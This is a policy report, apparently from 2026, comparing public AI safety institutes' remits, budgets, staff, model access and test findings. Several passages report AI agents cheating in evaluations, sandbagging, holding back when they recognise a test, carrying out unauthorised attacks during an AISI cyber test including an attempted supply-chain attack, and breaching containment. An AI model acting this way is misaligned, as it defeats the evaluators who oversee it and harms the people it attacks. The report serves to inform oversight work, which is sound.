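Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. Its main publications have been guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, which is attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the same year, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute.

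Singapore's institute recently addressed how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Singapore institute advises evaluators to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. A bank could use this method to test a customer-service assistant. The same method would help with a dangerous agent, since a model that behaves well in conversation may act differently when it has tools and a long task.

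Such guidance can matter a good deal for AGI-specific risk. If a standard made every evaluator try hard to draw out a model's full abilities, fewer dangerous models would be mistaken for safe ones. But standards have spread faster than the ability to run the tests. In the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries, about two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and about a fifth had them for controls on how people deploy AI. The survey relied on public information up to August 2026, and its compilers warn against using it to rank countries. Secrecy could explain some of the testing gap, because a government has more reason to publish a standard than the results of an attack on a model.

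Japan and Singapore partly qualify. They have technical staff and have helped lead international tests of AI agents, but neither is known for a standing programme on loss of control. Singapore did, however, host a conference in 2025 whose participants agreed on a list of global priorities for safety research, including ways to keep control of powerful systems.

South Korea and Canada come closer to the British model. South Korea's science ministry opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. Its remit included technical failures, misuse and potential loss of control. That is enough to count it as a public body for AGI-specific risk, although a remit is weaker evidence than a programme of published research, and it is unclear how much of the institute's work concerns loss of control.

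Canada's government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute the same month with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the industry ministry and works through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics. It is also a partner in the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by AISI, which gives it a programme directly on AGI-specific risk. In a recent paper on what evaluators should disclose, the Canadian institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and methods. It made exceptions for details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Canada passes, though much of its capacity consists of grants to researchers outside the institute.

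Australia's institute is the newest. The government announced it in November 2025 with about A$30 million in funding and placed it in the industry department. Australian researchers had already contributed to international tests through Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency. The institute is public and has a remit to assess emerging risks, but it has had less than a year to build a research record, so it partly qualifies.

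India's information technology ministry announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a hub connecting universities and other partners. The associated government projects cover subjects such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and auditing, which fall outside AGI-specific risk. Judging by the institute's known programme, India does not have a public body for that risk.

### Studying AGI without testing it

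The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 ordered the US defence department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Unusually, the committee's instructions refer explicitly to AGI. It is to examine how AGI might develop, what it could mean for the military, and how the department should adopt and oversee it. Its members are senior officials, and their main output is to be a report to Congress.

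The committee would pass the first two parts of the test more easily than most safety institutes. It fails the third because its members are officials who commission forecasts and plan policy, not researchers who can examine a model. It also plans how armed forces should use AGI, so it may recommend strong human control but also faster adoption to stay ahead of China. Even with a laboratory, it would therefore be a poor substitute for a body whose main concern was safety.

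The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't pass either, but for a different reason, which is that it cannot discover anything that researchers with access to the models have missed or kept secret. Like the UN's climate panel, it reviews evidence and leaves policy to governments. The General Assembly set the panel's terms in August 2025, and its 40 experts released a preliminary report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in July 2026. Governments then discussed AI at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. For a country with no experts of its own, a trusted summary of what others know about loss of control may be more useful than a small national institute.

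### The international network

Several of these bodies work together in a network formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members.

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. The new name fits the network's output, which has been mostly about how to measure AI systems and much less about which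 systems are too dangerous to release.

Its joint tests are the most concrete part of this work. In an exercise published in February 2025, members tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and every other member except the United States took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This matters for loss of control as well as misuse, because a user or another agent could get around a safeguard that works only in English by switching to a language such as Swahili.

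In a second exercise, published that July, the same three countries led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and of how they behaved in cybersecurity tasks (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The cybersecurity tests are the most relevant to AGI-specific risk, because an agent needs similar skills to break out of a test environment. The exercise was mainly meant to improve shared testing methods, so it can't show that any particular agent is safe.

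In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises independent evaluators on tests in which software grades a model's answers. It recommends that evaluators decide beforehand what to measure, check that a benchmark measures it, adjust their prompts enough to avoid underestimating the model, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

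The document leaves out most of the methods needed to evaluate loss-of-control risk. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It mainly helps evaluators measure a model's ability to undermine control, and only where the model can demonstrate that ability by answering questions. The network's members seem to have left the other methods out because they could agree on these first. They refer evaluators to other guidance on agents, and AISI expects the network's next documents to focus particularly on agents.

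Agreement within the network may get harder as the subjects become more sensitive. In a February 2026 statement about the San Diego meeting on automated tests, the American institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Every member has its own interests, and common methods for grading benchmarks threaten few of them. A shared finding that a leading American model was too dangerous to release would be harder to agree on, and the network has no authority to produce one. China is not a member, so the network's methods don't automatically reach many of the strongest open-weight developers.

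Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is also not a reliable sign that a country has an institute. Kenya is a founding member, yet *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa.

### The view from states without an institute

Segun and colleagues, most of them researchers at African institutions, propose an African AI Safety Institute. Their plan also includes an annual forum under the African Union and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Only 26.8% of the African states they measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Some had teams that respond to computer security incidents, but these were not set up to study AI models.

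Most of their reasons are not about AGI. They describe altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election, and a Ghanaian youth group that used ChatGPT to produce political comments until OpenAI banned its accounts. They also worry about job losses, scarce computing power and dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies. They think the leading states' focus on technical problems could push social and economic harms out of international policy.

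An institute with these priorities might fail the second part of the test, but Segun and colleagues could fairly reply that the test reflects the concerns of countries that build frontier models. A Kenyan official has little influence over how OpenAI trains an agent, but could do something about faked recordings before the next election. With few specialists available, assigning them to work on loss of control might seem hard to justify.

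But a dangerous system may harm countries other than the one that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed from one company's servers to another's within days, and a similar agent could as easily reach a bank in Lagos. African institutions would then need someone who understood what was happening and had contacts at the developer. One continental institute could provide this instead of 54 national laboratories. It could keep a small group on autonomous AI while most of its staff worked on elections, languages and labour markets, much as the EU's office serves 27 states with a single safety unit.

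Twenty-nine countries also signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI development. Neither this organization nor the body in the Finnish and Norwegian proposal would pass the test yet, but if either acquires technical staff and a programme on loss of control, many countries could gain access to expertise without founding an institute.

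### Who passes

Five bodies qualify, although the American one does so narrowly and the South Korean one mainly because of its remit. One of the five belongs to the EU, so 31 countries have or share such a body. The table includes AISI and the American institute, CAISSI, for comparison. The American budget and its ratio to the British one come from Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. "Unclear" means that the figure is not established, though the body may have published one.

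| Body | Founded | Host or director | Staff and money | Work related to AGI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, United Kingdom | 2023 | Science ministry | About eight times CAISSI's budget | Model testing; research on alignment and control | Passes |
| CAISSI, United States | 2023 | Commerce department | $10 million a year | Model testing; standards for agents | Passes narrowly |
| European AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | About 40 in the safety unit; total budget unclear | Model evaluations; contracts on loss of control and agents | Passes |
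| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Industry ministry | Staff unclear; C$50 million over five years | Alignment funding; joint tests | Passes |
| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | 2024 | State laboratory under the science ministry | Unclear | Loss of control in its remit; joint tests | Passes on its remit |
| INESIA, France | 2025 | National security and business departments | Staff from four bodies; budget unclear | Evaluation methods; joint tests | In part |
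| AI Safety Institute, Japan | 2024 | Agency under the economy ministry | Unclear | Testing guides; co-led tests of agents | In part |
| AI Safety Institute, Singapore | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | System testing methods; co-led tests of agents | In part |
| AI Safety Institute, Australia | Announced 2025 | Industry department | Staff unclear; about A$30 million | Assessment of emerging risks | In part |
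| AI Safety and Development Association, China | 2025 | Unclear | Members' own staff and budgets | Members' risk frameworks and research | In part |
| AI Safety Institute, India | 2025 | Information technology ministry | Unclear | None established | Does not pass |
| AI Futures Steering Committee, United States | Ordered 2025 | Defence department | Senior officials; budget unclear | Forecasts and plans for AGI | Does not pass |
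| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | United Nations | 40 experts; budget unclear | Reviews of evidence | Does not pass |
| African AI Safety Institute | Proposed only | None | None | None | Does not pass |

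## The British and American institutes: money, staff and independence

Among public bodies, the British and American institutes have tested the most frontier models. In 2026 the British institute gained money and political attention, while the American one lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing its assessments of models. The American institute's troubles matter a good deal because most leading developers are American.

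### How AISI began and what it studies

AISI grew out of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. The taskforce became the institute at the Bletchley summit that November, according to the UK government's official biography *Nate Burnikell*. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

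The AI Security Institute lists seven research areas. Three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) are about loss of control, and the autonomy work includes measuring how well AI can do AI research by itself. The other four are cyber misuse, safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and society's resilience. Staff also study whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

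AISI also funds research elsewhere, partly through the Alignment Project, and says it can "mobilise" more than £15 million in grants. Some of that money may come from partners rather than from AISI's own budget.

### What changed when "Safety" became "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they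 came from.

Some critics thought the new remit was too narrow. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope and feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. This is a serious complaint about British AI policy in general, but it has little bearing on risks specific to AGI.

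The danger was that work on crime and terrorism would crowd out research on loss of control. There is little sign that this has happened. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously and that AISI was researching it. Without staff numbers for each team, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the balance between work on misuse and work on loss of control has shifted.

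### The American institute's new names and purposes

The American institute changed more. President Biden had it set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to support his executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and moved its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not indicate a programme on superintelligence.

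The institute's stated priorities are largely commercial and strategic. NIST (2026) listed five in March: supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, making the international environment favourable to American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include loss of control, but none of the five priorities mentions it. NIST says the institute's mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. AISI's research areas include no comparable duty.

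CAISI's researchers still do some relevant work. One team measures and improves the security of AI systems, including agents. The institute has published guidance on analysing test results statistically and research on agents that cheat in evaluations. Cheating was also the agents' most common motive in the Hugging Face attack. The institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led the team that aligned OpenAI's models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the institute was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

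### Why the published budget ratios differ

AISI receives £66 million per financial year. Mint reports that the government also gave it £240 million in 2025. That is a little over three and a half times the annual budget, so it is probably a multi-year settlement that includes the £66 million, and adding the two would double-count. In May 2026, The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million, or about $480 million.

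The government has since promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the money in October, and *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the industry body techUK, included the same sum after the Budget. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, although it specified three years for a smaller award to the AI Economics Institute. If AISI's money also covers three years, its budget will rise by £40 million a year, or about 60%. If it covers only one, the budget will almost triple for that year and then fall back.

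FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in regular funding in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, a period in which models improved greatly.

Transformer gave AISI "almost six times" the funding of its American counterpart, while ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, or 8.8 times the $10 million American appropriation, so one-ninth would be slightly closer than one-eighth. Transformer also counted $5 million from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, half of a $10 million loan split across two years. That raised the American total to $15 million and lowered the ratio to 5.9.

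Transformer's figure is the better estimate of what the institute could spend in 2026, though the appropriation is a better measure of what Congress has committed to. The loan probably comes from an award announced more than two years ago in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). MeriTalk reported then that $10 million would go to the Commerce Department to support the institute's growth. Such a loan can pay for equipment or short contracts, but it is a poor basis for hiring researchers the institute wants to keep.

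Both institutes can use resources outside their budgets. AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares the machines with other researchers, so its share is worth less than the full sum, but the access lets it run experiments that its cash budget might not cover.

### Counting the staff

Staff figures are less certain than budget figures. In May 2026, the New York Times reported that AISI had "roughly 100 employees". AISI itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper either counted only technical staff or gave too low a total. AISI's figure is at least double the number of technical staff in the September 2025 field estimate, which suggests fast growth, although that estimate probably missed people.

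CAISI doesn't publish a headcount. Transformer wrote that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, without giving either number. If that comparison used 100 people for AISI, the American institute had at most about 33. If it used all of AISI's employees, including the policy and operations teams, the American figure could be higher.

The field estimate implies a much wider gap because it listed no technical staff at the American institute, which can't be right. NIST describes CAISI's teams as small, but they include software engineers, research scientists, and specialists in cybersecurity and biological security. The ratio of more than three to one is therefore the better guide for July 2026, although ABC News has since reported departures from CAISI.

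### Proposals to give CAISSI more money

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write the American institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the institute would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise that amount.

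Obernolte argued for $100 million on the grounds that Congress expected the institute to do much more. At a hearing in July, he said that OpenAI's disclosure that week of the Hugging Face attack showed how urgent the institute's mission was. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that the institute could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, also supported a larger sum.

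Obernolte withdrew a $100 million amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need. Transformer gives more weight to a procedural rule that barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators. Both explanations could be true, since an amendment that was going to fail on procedure would have been easy to withdraw.

The table compares each American figure with AISI's regular £66 million (about $88 million). It leaves out the extra £120 million because the period it covers is unknown.

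| CAISSI's annual funding | Basis | AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Regular appropriation | 8.8 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the two-year loan | 5.9 |
| $20 million | Proposed in H.R. 9363 | 4.4 |
| $100 million | Proposed in the draft Great American AI Act | 0.9 |

Money alone would not give the institute influence over other agencies. No statute establishes it, so an administration that disliked it could close it or reassign its work. H.R. 9363 would make its position more secure, which might help it recruit, and would require a study of moving it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense. They reason that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding fault in an important American product.

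The broader draft bill would leave the institute in the Commerce Department but have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If Congress does not pass these measures before its current term ends in January 2027, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

### What the institutes have found

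AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. Its testers try to get past a model's safeguards, then tell the developer how they did it so it can fix the problem. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards by that measure, though AISI still found a way past every system.

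System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show that AISI's findings reach developers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from the American institute, according to Transformer. This is good evidence that AISI's testing is useful, but weaker evidence that the American institute found nothing, because it may have given its results to the companies or to other agencies in confidence. Two people familiar with the American institute's work told Transformer that its officials were still testing frontier models in the summer of 2026.

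In AISI's most striking recent results, from spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI gave the model explicit instructions and access in a controlled setting, so the test did not measure what it would choose to do without direction.

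By December, AISI was struggling to make tests that lasted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 in usage costs, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had planned for the test to last several months. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had examined a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. Those safeguards address misuse by ordinary customers, but they may not apply to an agent working inside a developer.

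Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American institute also assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. That assessment was among the last the institute published.

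Most of these published results are about misuse, either directly or because hacking is useful to criminals. AISI's work on alignment and control is harder to score as pass or fail, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its public test results therefore probably understate how much work it does on loss of control.

### The American institute loses its directors and its voice

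In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as the new head of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

The institute also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

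Its findings seem to have had little influence inside the government too. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the decision was formally the Commerce Department's. Fall attended technical meetings, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the outcome resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and those tests had little effect on it.

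### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026, CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute remained part of the Commerce Department.

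Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that displeased the president or the technology industry. If CAISI found that a new American model could evade monitoring just as the administration was celebrating the model's release, a researcher who reported to the White House might hesitate to say so plainly, and the public might never hear of it.

Supporters think being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, the people with influence were those the president listened to, and CAISSI's staff were not among them. An evaluation that reaches the right adviser before a decision may do more good than a careful public report a month later.

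The events of the spring suggest that the institute had little independence to lose. It was inside NIST when the White House removed Burns and when the institute's assessments stopped appearing. The move could still make things worse, because formal distance from the White House gives staff some grounds for refusing an improper request. It should become clear fairly soon whether the move brings any real gain. Its supporters will have been at least partly right if CAISSI starts publishing again, receives more than $10 million, or supplies the evidence for a decision to delay a model.

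Trump replaced Cairncross as national cyber director in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would do the job until the Senate voted on a permanent successor. Clayton also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. If the October plan still stands, some of CAISSI's senior staff now report partly to the official who runs the president's AI policy. This could help their work reach decision-makers more directly, but it leaves them less room to disagree with the policy.

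### AISI has moved closer to power as well

AISI made a similar move three months before the American institute, with much less controversy. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department that had housed AISI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* transferred responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The following month Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser on AI, became AISI's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ.

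The institute also lost its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advised the prime minister on AI. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had a new director ready when Beaumont left, but it named no successor for either of Leung's jobs when it announced her move.

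AISI has warned publicly about the risks of AI despite its closeness to ministers. In a letter to Burnham published on 30 November, de Zoete and his colleague Nate Burnikell said that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham used the letter to call for an international agreement under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

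The political setting makes this candour easier. Burnham wants international limits on AI, so a warning from AISI strengthens his case. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails, so the same letter from CAISI would have contradicted him. AISI's freedom to publish would be tested harder if it found a serious fault in a model that British ministers had just bought for the civil service, especially now that the Cabinet Office is responsible for both AISI and the civil service's adoption of AI.

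Members of Parliament have had more trouble reaching AISI than the prime minister has. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had requested a meeting in July for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when members would be away.

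## What public institutes can see, hire and require

An institute can use money to hire staff and buy computing power, but not to obtain a company's consent or a legal right to see a model. AISI has several times the budget of its American counterpart, yet it tests closed models only when their developers agree.

### Four levels of access

An evaluator using the public interface sees only what a customer sees. Suppose an institute tests whether a new model could help somebody attack an electricity grid, and the model refuses to answer. The refusal is evidence that the safeguards resist those particular prompts, but it is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them. The public interface is also available only after release, when it is too late to prevent the first misuse.

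Testing a model without safeguards shows what it is able to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, both released in June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would have learned mostly about the classifiers, while testing Mythos 5 would have shown more about what a thief or successful attacker would obtain.

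A model's written reasoning helps evaluators interpret its score. A model may fail a hacking test because it can't do the task, or because it recognised the test and held back. It may also pass by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators often can't tell these cases apart from the final answer alone, but a written plan to look for the answer key can reveal cheating. However, a model may leave its real reasons out of what it writes.

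Access to the weights allows the most thorough examination. Researchers can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal activity for signs of deception. AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI can examine Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in full without permission because anyone can download its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI guard their weights closely, so AISI would need their permission to examine their models as fully.

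Even with a model's weights, researchers can't tell how a company made it. AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the top models, according to The New York Times. They might therefore discover that an agent cheats but be unable to find out which rewards led it to cheat.

### What early access to Mythos secured

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview finished the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

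The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. In a second simulation, centred on industrial control systems, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI learned little about its skill with the industrial equipment.

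During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations without instructions to attack. AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The institute has since tightened its test environment and acknowledged that work remains. Access to dangerous models therefore also places a burden on an institute, which needs containment at least as good as a developer's. OpenAI's containment had failed in July 2026.

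Early access gave AISI time to study Mythos and gave the public an assessment that Anthropic hadn't written. It didn't give AISI a say over the release, and Anthropic had already announced that it would withhold the model by the time the findings came out. A voluntary agreement also doesn't guarantee access to a company's next model, or to one that the company uses only internally. AISI makes a separate agreement with each company, including Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. A company that let its agreement lapse would face no penalty.

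Anthropic has since made firmer promises to the American government. It offered official testers expanded early access to its models and safeguards, and help from its technical staff. The offer covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic would presumably decide which models those are.

### Pay and the movement of staff

AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year to earn AISI's maximum would take a pay cut of about 90%. The gap is large, but its exact size is hard to calculate because such packages often include shares and may cover several years.

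AISI has nevertheless grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff. It opened an early office in San Francisco, close to many potential recruits. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of its red teams, chose the institute over a technology job there after studying at Harvard. Low pay may hurt retention more than recruitment. Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Those who do will take their knowledge of its tests with them.

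A developer can also reassign staff much faster than a public institute can. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by transferring them from other teams. An institute facing a sudden problem would have to advertise for, interview and vet new staff, or reassign people from a staff that is already small.

Recruits from developers partly make up for what companies don't disclose. A researcher who has helped train a frontier model knows where its faults are likely to be and which of a company's answers to question further. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and Paul Christiano came to the American institute from OpenAI. Such a background can also be a political liability, as it was for Collin Burns, whom the White House removed.

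People also move from government to the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. In October 2026 he welcomed the government's plan for an AI Biosecurity Lab that Anthropic is helping to supply, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Companies gain people who understand how governments work, which may make cooperation easier. The risk, even without misconduct, is that an official who hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason to avoid a fight with it now.

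Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth avoided it by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. Requiring every recruit to sell their shares would remove the conflict, but it would cost the most for people with the most recent experience inside a successful developer.

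### Why cheap tests can mislead

AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, partly to control costs. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that this limit can determine the result.

AISI raised each model's token limit step by step and recorded how many tasks the model had solved at each point, rather than scoring it once at a fixed limit. It did this for cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the limit reached 10 million tokens or more, and some took as many as 50 million. No model could complete the 32-step network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

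Long tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. The longest tasks also tend to be the most worrying, since a serious attack or an escape from a developer's servers would take many steps.

AISI expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A government using the lower estimate might therefore greatly underestimate how much hacking a model could do.

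Low token limits can also hide how quickly models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon appeared to double every eight months at the lower limit, for example, it would double about every five months at the higher one.

The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, tested models on seven benchmarks. The token limits typical of published tests left substantial ability unmeasured in mathematics and cybersecurity, but much less in healthcare and software engineering. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it wrote. The relationship between human time and tokens is based only on cyber and software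 tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it.

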